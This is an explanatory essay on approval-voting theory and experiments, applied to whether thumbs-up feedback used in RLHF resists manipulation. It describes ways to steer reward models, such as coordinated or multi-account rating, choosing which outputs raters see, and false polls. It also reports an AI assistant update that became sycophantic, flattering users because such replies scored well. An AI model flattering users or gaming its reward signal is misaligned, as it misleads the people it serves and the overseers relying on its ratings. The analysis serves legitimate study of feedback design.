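# Approval voting and AI feedback: does rating by simple liking resist manipulation?

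## Approval voting, AI feedback and the argument that connects them

In approval voting, each voter may approve any number of options, and the option with the most approvals wins. Voters do not rank the options or give any option more than one vote. Brams and Fishburn set out much of the basic theory in *Approval Voting* (1978) and illustrated it with the 1970 race for a United States Senate seat in New York. The conservative James Buckley won with 39 percent of the vote, while two more liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, received 37 and 24 percent. Under approval voting, many of those two candidates' voters could have supported both. An estimate that Brams and Fishburn cite puts Goodell, who came last, in first place with about 59 percent, against about 55 percent for each of the others.

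When people press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an AI system's reply, they make a choice similar to approving or not approving a candidate on an approval ballot. Developers can use these ratings in training. Experiments suggest that many voters approve the candidates they like, without working out which ballot would serve them best. If the people who rate AI do the same, their feedback might be hard to manipulate. Whether that follows depends on what voting "by liking" means, how developers use the ratings, and what counts as manipulation.

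### The ballots in a small election

Suppose a club is choosing a restaurant for its dinner by approval voting, with a coin toss to settle ties. One member, Maria, values the Thai restaurant at 8, the Italian at 5, the Greek at 1 and the steakhouse at −4, where zero means she would be just as happy staying home.

Maria's complete ballot approves every option she values above zero: Thai, Italian and Greek. A ballot is sincere if the voter prefers every approved option to every unapproved one. Ballots that approve everything or nothing don't affect the result. Leaving those aside, Maria has three sincere ballots: Thai alone, Thai and Italian, or all three. Approving Thai and Greek but not Italian would be insincere.

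Endriss (2013) explains in *Sincerity and Manipulation under Approval Voting* why "truthful", a term some researchers use for the complete ballot, fits badly. An approval ballot cannot express a full ranking (four options allow 24 rankings but only 16 ballots), so a voter cannot report all her preferences. Scheuerman, Mattei and colleagues (2020) do refer to truthful votes in *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments*, but they give every candidate a numerical value for the voter, so zero can separate the candidates to approve from the rest.

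A liking heuristic is any rule for filling in a ballot based only on how much the voter likes each option, regardless of how others vote. One such rule is to approve every option whose liking is above zero. Another, "take the X best", is to approve only one's top X options. Maria could therefore vote purely by liking and cast any of her three sincere ballots, depending on where she draws the line.

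A best response, by contrast, depends on the other voters. It is the ballot with the highest expected benefit, given what the voter believes about the other ballots. Imagine two possible counts before Maria votes. In one, Thai and Italian are level on 10 approvals, with Greek on 6 and the steakhouse on 3. In the other, Italian and the steakhouse are level on 10, with Thai on 6 and Greek on 3. Her ballot then has these values to her:

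| Maria approves | Kind of ballot | Thai and Italian level | Italian and steakhouse level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | sincere; takes the 1 best | 8 | 0.5 |
| Thai, Italian | sincere; takes the 2 best | 6.5 | 5 |
| Thai, Italian, Greek | sincere and complete | 6.5 | 5 |
| Thai, Greek | insincere | 8 | 0.5 |

If Maria knows that Thai and Italian are tied, she should approve only Thai to break the tie. If she knows that Italian and the steakhouse are tied, she should approve Italian as well. Usually she has incomplete information, meaning that she knows only partly, or not at all, how the others vote. Suppose she gives the Thai–Italian tie a probability of *p* and the Italian–steakhouse tie a probability of 1 − *p*. Approving only Thai then has an expected value of 8*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), and approving both Thai and Italian has an expected value of 6.5*p* + 5(1 − *p*). Approving only Thai is better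 only if *p* is above three quarters.

Working this out takes a fair amount of effort even for a dinner, and real elections are harder. To find the best response in elections with five candidates, Scheuerman and colleagues had to compare all 32 possible ballots while allowing for votes still to come. A voter who simply approves the candidates they like doesn't have to predict other votes or calculate anything.

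### How ratings train a language model

The main method for training AI on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe. Developers begin with a language model that can only continue a piece of text, and train it on examples of questions and good answers until it responds like an assistant. The feedback then comes in:

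1. The model writes outputs in response to many prompts, and people judge them. These raters may be paid workers, ordinary users or invited members of the public. Most often a rater sees two outputs and picks the better one, but some systems ask for a simple approval or disapproval of a single output.
2. Developers use the judgments to fit a reward model. This is a second model, trained to predict how highly people would rate an output and to express the prediction as a number. It can score outputs that no rater has ever seen.
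3. The assistant writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from where it started.

The harder that last step pushes, the more a small mistake in the reward model can change behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal case, in which training multiplies the original probability of an output with score *r* by a factor proportional to e^(β*r*), where β sets how hard the training pushes. If two outputs start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.5, the better-scoring one ends up about 1.6 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 148 times as likely when β is 10.

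Developers now combine RLHF at this stage of training with tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, find that training recipes changed more in the past year than in the three years before it. AI systems also supply some of the judgments that people used to give, though according to Lambert, the exact balance of human and AI feedback behind the latest models is unknown. Ratings matter most for qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as style and tone.

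### Feedback as a kind of election

Raters often disagree, but a single reward model must give each output one score. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting the model therefore amounts to combining conflicting preferences, whether or not the developers think of it that way. How groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions is the subject of social choice theory, a mathematical field that dates from the 1950s and, in an older form, from the eighteenth century.

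The best-known call to bring the two fields together is *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. The paper argues that developers should decide openly whom they ask for feedback, in what form, and by what rule they combine the answers, and it lists approval and disapproval votes among the possible forms. One of its proposals is to have a jury judge the same set of outputs and to apply an explicit voting rule to the jurors' rankings before anyone fits a reward model.

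They also carry over a worry from voting theory. A voting rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, and a classic result from the 1970s implies that no reasonable voting rule is strategyproof. Conitzer and colleagues accept that voters who know little about one another may have less incentive to manipulate. But they add that designers often cannot guarantee this ignorance, and they compare relying on it to protecting a computer by keeping its workings secret. A habit of voting by liking would protect better, because people with the habit would not exploit information about others even if they had it.

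### The argument

Stated in full, the argument from voters to AI feedback has three premises:

1. Voters with incomplete information approve what they like instead of working out a best response.
2. People who rate AI outputs are in a similar position.
3. Nobody can manipulate ratings that people give by liking.

Therefore, approval-style feedback resists manipulation.

The claim about voters can be tested by experiment, and the evidence is mixed. Scheuerman and colleagues tested 104 people online and found that in many situations most of them cast neither the complete ballot nor the best response. In an earlier experiment they cite, the most common approach was to approve a few favourites. That still counts as voting by liking, but it leaves out other options the voter likes.

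The comparison between voters and raters is looser. Dai and Fleisig (2024) set out the differences in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. An election usually has a fixed list of candidates, and every voter sees all of them. A rater sees a few outputs from an unlimited supply, and different raters see different ones. An election ends with a winner, while RLHF produces a function for scoring new outputs. These differences make a best response even harder to find for a rater than for Maria, which helps the argument. But raters may not share Maria's interest in the result. She cares where the club eats, while a paid rater may care mainly about being paid, and a user may press a button without thinking about training.

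The claim that rating by simple liking resists manipulation can be nearly true by definition or highly doubtful, depending on what "manipulation" means.

### Four meanings of manipulation

In voting theory, manipulation usually means that one person gives a false rating to shift the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with scores from 0 to 10. A rater thinks an output deserves a 3 and expects two others to each give it a 6. If the developers average the scores, an honest 3 produces a 5. By reporting 0, the rater lowers the average to 4, closer to the 3 they wanted. Approvals leave less room to exaggerate, but a rater can still reject an output they like or approve one they dislike.

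A habit of sincere rating directly counters this threat, because someone who ignores other people's ratings has no reason to compensate for them. But a voter can still adjust a ballot to influence the result without breaking the rule of sincerity. If Maria leaves out the Italian restaurant to help the Thai one, her ballot is sincere, yet Scheuerman and colleagues would call it strategic because it omits a restaurant she likes. A voter who approves only one favourite out of habit would submit the same ballot, so the ballot alone does not reveal the motive.

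The habit may not protect against other threats, such as coordination, in which a group agrees to push the ratings in a chosen direction or one person does the same through many accounts. An organised minority can do this even if most raters are sincere. Dai and Fleisig consider strategyproofness "a less pressing concern" in RLHF than in elections, partly because there are so many possible outputs. In support, they cite work on simple classifiers in which about a tenth of the evaluators had to act together to change the trained model substantially. That result is more reassuring about a lone rater than about a coordinated group.

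Someone can also steer the result by choosing which outputs people rate. Halpern and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, a reward model fitted to pairwise choices ranks each output by the average share of raters who prefer it to another output in the set. Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer output A to B, 55 percent prefer A to C, and 80 percent prefer B to C. A averages 62.5 percent and B averages 55, so A leads. Adding a paraphrase of C that raters judge exactly as they judge C lowers A's average to 60 and raises B's to about 63, so B leads even though no rater has changed their mind.

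Approvals avoid this problem if raters judge each output on its own merits, but not if they approve a fixed number of the best outputs they are shown. If the club listed the Thai restaurant's two dining rooms as separate options and Maria approved her top two, both approvals would go to the Thai restaurant and the Italian restaurant would lose her approval. The choice of prompts also matters, since a reward model fitted to a handpicked set may be unreliable on other prompts.

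The last threat is that training can produce a model that wins approval without deserving it, even when nobody is dishonest. The reward model only approximates what people want (Lambert calls it "at best a proxy objective"), and training favours whatever scores well on it. If raters sincerely enjoy hearing that they are right, the model can become sycophantic, meaning that it flatters people or agrees with them because they rate that highly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it validate almost anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked good on OpenAI's own metrics.

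## When an honest approval ballot is also the best ballot

Approval voting is strategyproof when voters sort the options into good and bad and draw no finer distinctions. With finer preferences, the best ballot depends on how other people vote.

### Options that are simply good or bad

If a voter likes some options equally and dislikes the rest equally, she should approve every option she likes and none that she dislikes. Learning how other people vote would not change her ballot. Approving one more option she likes may change nothing, bring that option into a tie for first place, or break a tie in its favour. None of these makes an option she dislikes more likely to win. For the same reason, approving an option she dislikes never makes one she likes more likely to win.

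Brams and Fishburn proved that approval voting is the only system in which voters name candidates on a single ballot, without ranking them, that is strategyproof for every possible division of the candidates into good and bad. Under plurality voting, where each person votes for one candidate, a voter who likes two candidates equally has to guess which has the better chance of winning.

If everyone has such preferences and votes this way, the option with the most approvals also never loses a head-to-head vote against another option. The people who prefer option X to option Y are those who approve X but not Y, so X beats Y exactly when X has more approvals.

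The protection extends to elections with several winners, as long as the organisers simply count approvals. *Computational Aspects of Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2014) shows this for voters who value each winner at either 0 or 1, with a fixed order for settling ties. Three other ways of counting the same ballots lack this protection. One, satisfaction approval voting, splits each person's vote equally among the options they approve. Suppose there are two places to fill and a voter likes X and Y. X is certain to win, and Y is 0.6 of a vote behind Z. An honest ballot gives Y half a vote, which is not enough. If the voter drops X, Y gets a full vote and both of the voter's options win.

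Even plain counting loses its protection once voters have finer preferences, as the survey *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) points out.

### Why finer preferences change this

In 1973, the philosopher Allan Gibbard published a theorem showing that no adjustment to the rules could fix the problem. It covers any procedure in which people choose from a set of permitted actions and those actions determine the outcome without any element of chance. If there are at least three possible outcomes and no single person can dictate the result, then for some preferences the best action depends on what other people do. The economist Mark Satterthwaite proved a similar result for ranked ballots in 1975, now known as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

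Gibbard's theorem applies to approval ballots too, because it doesn't restrict the form of a voter's actions. The good/bad case is consistent with the theorem, which rules out procedures that are strategyproof for all preferences but allows ones that are strategyproof for a narrow class of them.

Omar is voting on four options, A, B, C and D, which are worth 10, 7, 2 and 1 to him. Brams and Fishburn showed that, however the others vote, he should approve his favourite, A, and not approve his least favourite, D. That leaves four ballots: A alone, A and B, A and C, or A, B and C. For each of these, no other ballot is always as good and sometimes better.

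Three of the four ballots are sincere and, as with Maria's ballots, the best of the three depends on which options are tied for first. The political scientist Richard Niemi objected in 1984 that approval voting "almost begs the voter to think and behave strategically" (quoted in Laslier 2006, *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*).

### A voter who knows the other ballots

Suppose Omar finds out exactly how everyone else has voted. Would he ever do better with an insincere ballot? Endriss works through a case in which a voter's first choice has 9 approvals, the second 10, the third 9 and the fourth 10. With Omar's values and a fair draw to settle ties, his four reasonable ballots give these results:

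| Omar approves | Result | Value to Omar |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B and D tie | 6 |
| A and B | B wins | 7 |
| A, B and C | B wins | 7 |
| A and C | all four tie | 5 |

The insincere ballot, which approves A and C, does worst here, and no other set of values would make it the best. It would beat approving A alone only if C were worth more than the average of all four options, and it would beat a ballot that elects B only if B were worth less than that average. These conditions cannot both hold for someone who prefers B to C.

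Endriss proved that this holds in general, for any number of options and any set of other ballots, if the voter compares ties in a reasonable way. The proof takes for granted that nobody ranks a tie above its best member or below its worst. It then adds two assumptions:

- Replacement: suppose an option outside the tie is better than one inside it. At least one of three changes then leaves the voter no worse off: swapping the two, adding the better one, or removing the worse one.
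- Deletion: if the voter would rather have the whole tie than one particular member of it on its own, removing that member leaves the voter no worse off.

Anyone who expects a fair draw and values a tie at the average of its members meets both conditions. The proof for such voters is short, and *The Basic Approval Voting Game* (Laslier and Sanver, 2010) gives a version of it. When only the other ballots are counted, each option is in the lead, one approval behind, or too far behind to win. If Omar approves any leader, only the leaders he approves can win. His best result is then to elect his favourite leader, which he can do by approving it and everything he likes more. If he approves no leader, they all stay in the tie, and he can only add options that were one approval behind. He does best to add those worth more than the highest average he can reach. In both cases he approves everything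 above some point in his own ranking, so his ballot is sincere.

The assumptions can fail if ties are not settled by a fair draw. Suppose a chair settles them by personal taste, and Omar thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the chair likes A best and a 20 percent chance that the chair ranks C first and D second. With the same approvals as before, voting for A and C produces the four-way tie, now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 to him. Voting for A alone keeps C out of the tie, so a chair who would have picked C picks D, and the ballot is worth only 8.2. Electing B is still worth 7, so the insincere ballot for A and C is now his best. Omar's preferences break the deletion condition because he prefers the four-way tie to C winning outright, yet removing C from the tie hurts him.

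Such differences explain why earlier writers disagreed about whether approval voting can reward insincerity. Brams and Fishburn made weaker assumptions about ties than Endriss, so they could guarantee a sincere best response only for voters who sort the options into at most three levels.

Where Endriss's theorem applies, it guarantees that some sincere ballot is a best response, but not that every sincere ballot is. Approval voting is therefore still not strategyproof, because the voter has to work out which sincere ballot to cast. If B were worth 3 to Omar instead of 7, the three-way tie would be worth about 4.7 to him and a win for B only 3, so he should approve A alone. Someone who knows the other ballots can thus exploit that knowledge without approving a worse option while leaving out a better one.

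### Approving the first and third choice

Brams and Fishburn describe a case in which a voter with four options does best by approving the first and third but not the second. Suppose everyone except Omar sees A and B as equally good and C and D as equally bad, or the other way round. They all approve one pair or the other, so A and B are level, and so are C and D. Omar doesn't know which pair is ahead, but he expects a lead of more than one vote. If he thinks the two cases equally likely, his ballots have these values:

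| Omar approves | A and B lead | C and D lead | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.5 | 5.75 |
| A and B | 8.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| A, B and C | 8.5 | 2 | 5.25 |
| A and C | 10 | 2 | 6 |

This is compatible with Endriss's theorem. If Omar knew that A and B were ahead, approving A alone would do as well as approving A and C. If he knew that C and D were ahead, approving A, B and C would do as well. The insincere ballot is better only because Omar has to vote without knowing which pair is ahead. Endriss gives a version with one other voter, who is equally likely to approve either pair.

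The example matters for the argument about AI feedback, which relies on incomplete information to discourage manipulation. Here incomplete information is the very thing that makes an insincere ballot worthwhile. How often this happens depends on which ties are likely. Robert Weber, who proposed approval voting in the 1970s and named it, treats the question in a later article, also titled *Approval Voting*. Let *u*ᵢ be the value of option *i* to the voter, and *p*ᵢⱼ the probability that, if the race is close, it is close between *i* and *j*. The expected gain from approving *i* is then proportional to

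Gᵢ = Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other options. The voter should approve *i* if this number is positive. In Omar's case the only possible close races are A against B and C against D, with a probability of one half each. The gains are 1.5 for A, −1.5 for B, 0.5 for C and −0.5 for D, so he should approve A and C.

Here Omar likes B's only rival more than B, and C's only rival less than C. Weber shows that the best ballot is always sincere if the relative chances of two options being in a close race are the same against every other opponent. For example, if B is twice as likely as C to be in a close race with A, B must also be twice as likely as C to be in one with D. The voter can then compare every option with the same weighted average, in which likely contenders count for more. Weber calls this assumption "not-unreasonable", but it is least plausible when the options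 come in similar pairs that people tend to approve or reject together.

### The rule for a voter with no information

A voter who knows nothing about the other ballots has no reason to think one close race more likely than another. Let every *p*ᵢⱼ equal the same number *p*, and let there be *k* options with an average value of *ū*. The formula becomes

Gᵢ = *p*[(*k* − 1)*u*ᵢ − (sum of the other values)] = *pk*(*u*ᵢ − *ū*).

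This is positive exactly when *u*ᵢ is greater than *ū*, so the best response is to approve every option worth more than the average option.

Omar's four options are worth 10, 7, 2 and 1, an average of 5, so he should approve A and B. The gains from the individual approvals are 20*p*, 8*p*, −12*p* and −16*p*, and adding them up gives the value of each ballot:

| Omar approves | Expected gain |
|---|---|
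| A | 20*p* |
| A and B | 28*p* |
| A, B and C | 16*p* |
| A, B, C and D (the complete ballot) | 0 |

All four of Omar's values are above zero, so his complete ballot approves everything. It raises every total by one, so it doesn't change the result. The same rule would have Maria, who valued her restaurants at 8, 5, 1 and −4, leave out the Greek restaurant. She likes it a little, but its value of 1 is below her average of 2.5.

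The above-average rule is a liking heuristic, since voters need only their own values to apply it. Voting by liking can therefore also be the best response when a voter has no information about how others will vote. This supports the argument that sincere approval resists manipulation, but only for voters who approve the options they value above average. Omar would also cast the best ballot if he habitually approved his top two options, but not if he approved only his favorite or everything he liked.

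Under the above-average rule, an approval also depends on the other options. If Omar were choosing between only A and B, the average would be 8.5 and he would no longer approve B, although B would still be worth 7 to him. Whoever chooses the options can therefore change which ones he approves without changing his opinion of any of them.

When everyone votes this way, the results are fairly good. Weber measured how much of the possible improvement over a random choice each voting system achieves in a large electorate, if voters' values are independent and random. With three candidates and sincere voters, approval voting achieves 87.5 percent and plurality voting 75 percent. The Borda rule, under which voters give candidates points by rank, achieves 86.6 percent.

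### When voters have polls

Voters in large elections usually know more than this, because they have seen polls. For them Laslier derived a simple procedure that he later named the Leader Rule. The voter identifies the option most likely to win and the one most likely to come second. They approve everything they prefer to the expected leader, and they approve the leader too if they prefer it to the runner-up. They approve nothing else. For Omar the rule works out as follows:

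| Expected leader | Expected runner-up | Omar approves |
|---|---|---|
| A | any | A |
| B | A | A |
| B | C or D | A and B |
| C | A or B | A and B |
| C | D | A, B and C |
| D | any | A, B and C |

The rule follows from the chances of different ties in a very large electorate. Laslier assumes that each approval has a small, independent chance of not being recorded. These errors make any tie for first place possible, though very unlikely. If an option that trails in the polls does tie for first, the other option in the tie will almost certainly be the leader, so the voter only needs to compare the trailing option with the leader. The leader is most likely to tie with the runner-up, so the voter compares the leader with that option. Ties among three or more options are so rare that the voter can ignore them.

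Every ballot in the table is sincere, because the cut-off always falls just above or just below the leader. Only the order of Omar's preferences matters, so he would cast the same ballots if B were worth 9.9 to him instead of 7.

One reason to expect people to vote by liking is that finding a best response takes too much effort. The Leader Rule weakens this reason, because a voter who follows it needs to know only which two options are ahead. The rule also gives anyone who can influence the polls some influence over the ballots. If C is really in first place and D in second, Omar should approve A, B and C. But if a false poll showed A in the lead, he would approve A alone, and C would lose an approval it needed against D.

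*Strategic Voting in Multi-Winner Elections with Approval Balloting* (Laslier and Van der Straeten, 2016) works out the rule for elections with several winners. A voter should approve an expected winner if they prefer it to the strongest expected loser, and an expected loser if they prefer it to the weakest expected winner.

Because the two comparisons differ, the best ballot can be insincere. Suppose there are two places to fill, the polls put the options in the order C, A, D, B, and Omar ranks them A, B, C, D. He approves A and C because he prefers both to D, their most likely rival for a place. He doesn't approve B because its most likely rival is A, which he prefers. Once again he approves his first and third choices but not his second. This can happen whenever there are at least two places to fill and at least two options will lose.

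*How long is a piece of string?* (2017) proves that a voter who knows all the other ballots also has a sincere best response when there are several winners, so an insincere ballot can beat every sincere one only when the voter is uncertain about the other ballots. The paper stresses that the rule is still not strategyproof.

Limiting the number of approvals also creates problems, because voters must save them for close races. Laslier and Van der Straeten describe an election with 85 voters, two places to fill and a limit of two approvals each. A newcomer could be everyone's first choice and still lose, because almost all the voters use both approvals on closer contests and no voter gains by switching alone.

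They also compared their theory with the ballots of 502 people in Zurich's 2011 government election, in which voters could support up to seven of nine registered candidates. The theory correctly predicted about 70 percent of the decisions on individual candidates. But someone who simply approves the candidates they like will often make the same choices, so this doesn't show that the voters were thinking strategically.

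### Whether strategic approval improves the result

Strategic voting need not make the outcome worse. Laslier proved that under certain conditions it elects the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option one-on-one. Suppose everyone follows the Leader Rule and the election confirms the poll they relied on. Each voter has approved either the leader or the runner-up, but not both. Since the leader is ahead, more than half of the voters approved it. The voters who approved any other option are those who prefer it to the leader, and they make up less than half. The leader therefore beats every other option one-on-one.

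The proof requires a large electorate, an outcome without ties, and a Condorcet winner, which does not always exist. When there is none, a majority prefers some other option to whichever one leads the polls, and the Leader Rule then puts another option ahead.

Electing the Condorcet winner is not necessarily an improvement. Suppose a dinner club with 100 members is choosing among three restaurants:

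| Restaurant | Value to 55 members | Value to 45 members | Approvals, above-average rule | Approvals, Leader Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 10 | 1 | 55 | 55 |
| Italian | 8 | 10 | 100 | 45 |
| Steakhouse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If every member approves the restaurants they value above average, the Italian restaurant wins with 100 approvals. If they hold a poll first and then follow the Leader Rule, the 55 members who prefer Thai food withdraw their approval from the Italian restaurant, and the Thai restaurant wins. The Thai restaurant is the Condorcet winner, but its average value to the members is only 5.95, compared with 8.9 for the Italian, because the 55 gain a little from the switch while the other members lose a lot.

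In a small group, strategic voters may not elect the Condorcet winner. Laslier and Sanver give an example with three voters and four options. Each voter has a different favourite, which they value at 10, and all three value the fourth option at 3. Each values one of the remaining two options at 1 and the other at 0. If they all approve only their favourites, the three-way tie is worth about 3.67 to each of them. If one voter also approved the fourth option, it would join the tie and lower that value to 3.5. So nobody has a reason to change, and the fourth option gets no approvals even though it would beat each of the others head-to-head by two votes to one.

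Repeated polls may also fail to reach the Condorcet winner in a large electorate. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (2020) examines what happens when voters with the same preferences all react to a poll together. A voter who expects like-minded voters to switch at the same time may have a better strategy than the Leader Rule. With a modified rule, the polls can cycle or settle on a candidate other than the Condorcet winner. In one simulated case with six candidates, the Condorcet winner was elected from only 3 of the 30 possible poll results.

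A different measure of success is how often the option with the highest total value to the voters wins. *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* (Lehtinen, 2008) uses this measure in computer simulations with three candidates and 2,001 voters. In one version, voters approved the candidates they valued above average. In the other, voters received imprecise information about the candidates' support, estimated the chance of each tie, and approved a candidate if the expected gain from doing so was positive. Lehtinen ran 2,000 elections for each combination of assumptions.

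Approval voting usually chose the candidate with the highest total value, whether voters were honest or strategic. Strategic voting typically raised the success rate, and the benefit was clearer with only 21 voters, although groups that small had lower success rates overall. Strategic voting also tended to make the Condorcet winner lose more often, so the pattern was roughly the opposite of the one in the dinner club.

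Under the Leader Rule, voters have a clear idea of who is ahead, so only the order of their preferences affects which candidates they approve. Lehtinen's voters are less sure who is ahead, so how much they value a candidate still matters. In one set of simulations, about 87 percent of voters also approved their second choice when it was a widely valued candidate, compared with about 12 percent when it was one that people generally valued little. These extra approvals helped the candidates with broad support.

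Better information could make the outcome worse. When the signals also reflected how strongly other people felt, some voters became convinced that their favourite had no chance. Almost all of them then approved their second choice, even if they valued it little, and the candidate with the highest total value won less often.

These benefits depend on everyone adjusting their ballots in a similar way, so that the votes a candidate gains and loses through strategy reflect how much people value that candidate. In each simulation, all the voters followed the same rule and had information of the same quality. Lehtinen's results therefore don't show what happens when a few well-informed people vote strategically and everyone else votes by liking.

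## How people fill in approval ballots in experiments and elections

Researchers need to know which candidates each voter likes, as well as which ones they approved, to tell whether people vote by liking. In an experiment, they can set these preferences by paying each participant a fixed sum that depends on which candidate wins. In real elections, they usually have only the ballots.

### A voting game with money at stake

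In the most detailed experiment, Scheuerman and colleagues recruited 104 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person received $1 plus a bonus of up to $8 that depended on the election results. In every election, participants saw five candidates, the number of approvals each already had, and how much they would earn if that candidate won. A fair draw settled ties.

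The researchers varied the number of winners and the number of other ballots still missing, which was zero, one or three. All 104 participants voted in single-winner elections. Then 50 of them voted in elections with two winners and 54 in elections with three, and both groups earned the sum of the amounts for each winner. When no ballots were missing, the participant voted last and could in principle work out the result of every possible ballot.

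| Share of ballots | 1 winner | 2 winners | 3 winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ballot | 33.6% | 33.6% | 46.1% |
| Take the X best | 50.6% | 43.8% | 34.4% |
| Best response | 25.6% | 38.4% | 49.6% |

The first two rows don't overlap, because "take the X best" here covers only ballots that leave out some candidate the voter values. The third row overlaps with both, since either kind of ballot can also be the best response. So in single-winner elections, about five in six ballots fitted one of two simple rules based on liking, and only a quarter were best responses, including some from people who hadn't calculated anything.

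### Leaving out a candidate worth one cent

In the election that the researchers call Scenario 1a, the candidates had these values and approvals:

| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the participant | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0 | $0.25 |
| Approvals so far | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose there is one winner and no ballots are missing. D is ahead by one approval, so any candidate the participant approves will catch up with D and join a tie for first place. Each extra approval therefore adds another name to the draw:

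| Participant approves | Tied for first | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| E | D, E | $0.125 |
| E, B | B, D, E | $0.117 |
| E, B, A | A, B, D, E | $0.100 |
| E, B, A, C (the complete ballot) | all five | $0.082 |

The best response is to approve only the favourite. The complete ballot pays no better than picking a winner at random from the five candidates. A voter who follows the above-average rule, which is best for a voter with no information, would approve E and B and lose less than a cent.

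Few participants cast the complete ballot. With one winner, 15.4 percent did so, and about 78 percent of all ballots approved the voter's top X candidates, for some number X. But only 21.5 percent were best responses, because people usually approved too many candidates. In single-winner elections of this type, 57.9 percent of ballots approved two or three candidates.

Scenario 1b kept the same five values but put the one-cent candidate in the lead. Approving the leader now made it win outright, so a complete ballot paid one cent, compared with 13 cents for approving only the favourite. Casting a complete ballot therefore cost 12 cents, up from about 4. Still, 14.7 percent of participants cast one, almost the same share as before, and the share who took the X best was again about 78 percent. (The two papers on this experiment give 77.8 and 78.8 percent for the two scenarios, but in opposite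 order.) This is some of the clearest evidence that people looked at the candidates' values and gave little attention to the vote totals.

Missing ballots made no significant difference in either scenario. When ballots were missing in the two-winner scenario, the best response changed from approving one candidate to approving two, but participants did not adjust. The number of winners mattered more. With three winners, 61.7 percent of ballots approved exactly three candidates, perhaps because people treated the number of winners as a hint about how many to approve.

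The order of the elections makes the finding about missing ballots less certain. Participants always began with no ballots missing, then had one missing, then three, and they saw the result after each vote. Any effect of uncertainty was therefore mixed with the effect of practice.

### Hopeless elections and disliked candidates

In other scenarios, participants did respond to the totals. In one, two worthless candidates had four approvals each and the three valued candidates had one each. With no ballots missing, no vote could earn the participant any money, and 22.7 percent approved nobody. With three ballots missing, a valued candidate had a small chance, and only 2.6 percent approved nobody. The values were the same in both cases, so a rule based only on liking can't explain the change. Across this scenario, 44.2 percent of ballots were complete, which was also the best response whenever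 the ballot could affect the result.

Another scenario included a candidate who would cost the participant a dollar. This candidate was level on four approvals with the favourite, worth 25 cents, and a worthless candidate. The other two, worth 10 and 5 cents, had three approvals each. In the single-winner elections, behaviour changed as more ballots went missing:

| Participant approves | None missing | 1 missing | 3 missing |
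|---|---|---|---|
| Only the favourite | 46.1% | 35.6% | 23.1% |
| Every candidate of positive value | 29.8% | 36.5% | 30.8% |
| Everyone except the disliked candidate | 5.8% | 4.8% | 17.3% |

Scheuerman and colleagues call the last of these ballots regret minimisation. It includes the worthless candidate, whose victory would at least prevent the loss of a dollar. With three ballots missing, it was narrowly the best response. If every missing ballot is equally likely, it is worth about 2.9 cents and the complete ballot about 2.6. Participants are unlikely to have calculated this difference. More probably, the risk of a large loss led some of them to add approvals as a precaution.

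Complete ballots were most common when the valued candidates were close in value. In a scenario with candidates worth 20, 15 and 10 cents and two worth nothing, 49.7 percent of ballots were complete with one winner and 81.5 percent with three. The three-winner figure is hard to interpret, because people who approved their top three candidates just to match the number of winners would cast the same ballot. Still, the contrast with Scenario 1a suggests that people judge candidates against one another, since they often approved a third choice worth half as much as their favourite but seldom a fourth choice worth a twenty-fifth as much.

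The paper lists the complete ballot as the best response in the single-winner version of this scenario with no ballots missing. But by the paper's own values, approving the top two pays slightly more (11.7 cents against 11.3), so the true share of best responses in the experiment is probably a little lower than the reported 25.6 percent.

### Whether individuals keep to one rule

The argument about AI feedback relies on individuals habitually voting the same way, and overall shares don't show whether they do. An earlier study, *Heuristics in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues, 2019), looked at this directly. In it, 129 undergraduates voted in four elections with two or three winners. Each participant always voted last, and the payments were hypothetical.

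Only 12.4 percent of the ballots were complete and 24.2 percent were best responses, while 55.8 percent fitted one of the simple rules the researchers had identified beforehand. One of those rules was to follow the leader whatever its value. When two worthless candidates had a large lead, 13 of the 129 students approved only those two, so they cannot have been voting by liking.

Most students did not keep to a single rule from one election to the next. Nine used the "take the X best" rule in all four elections, and another twelve used it in three. Nobody cast a complete ballot every time, though five did so in three elections. Another five voted strategically with consistency, finding the best response in every election that had one.

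### A model that weighs liking against chances

Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues (2020) also used the 2020 experiment to test several models of how people vote, in *Modeling Voters in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*. In the most successful, the attainability-utility model with threshold, people approve a candidate if a combination of the candidate's value and chance of winning is high enough. It builds on a model that Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues (2018) devised in *Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information* for elections in which each person has one vote.

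A candidate's "attainability" is a rough measure of how likely it seems to win. In a single-winner election with no ballots missing, it is

*a*ⱼ = ½ + (1/π) arctan[*β*(*s*ⱼ/*r* − 1/*m*)],

where *s*ⱼ is the candidate's number of approvals, *r* is the total for all candidates, and *m* is the number of candidates. A candidate with exactly an equal share of the approvals scores one half. The number *β* differs between people and sets how sharply attainability rises as a candidate gains support. With several winners, the required share falls. With missing ballots, the model takes an average over the possible totals.

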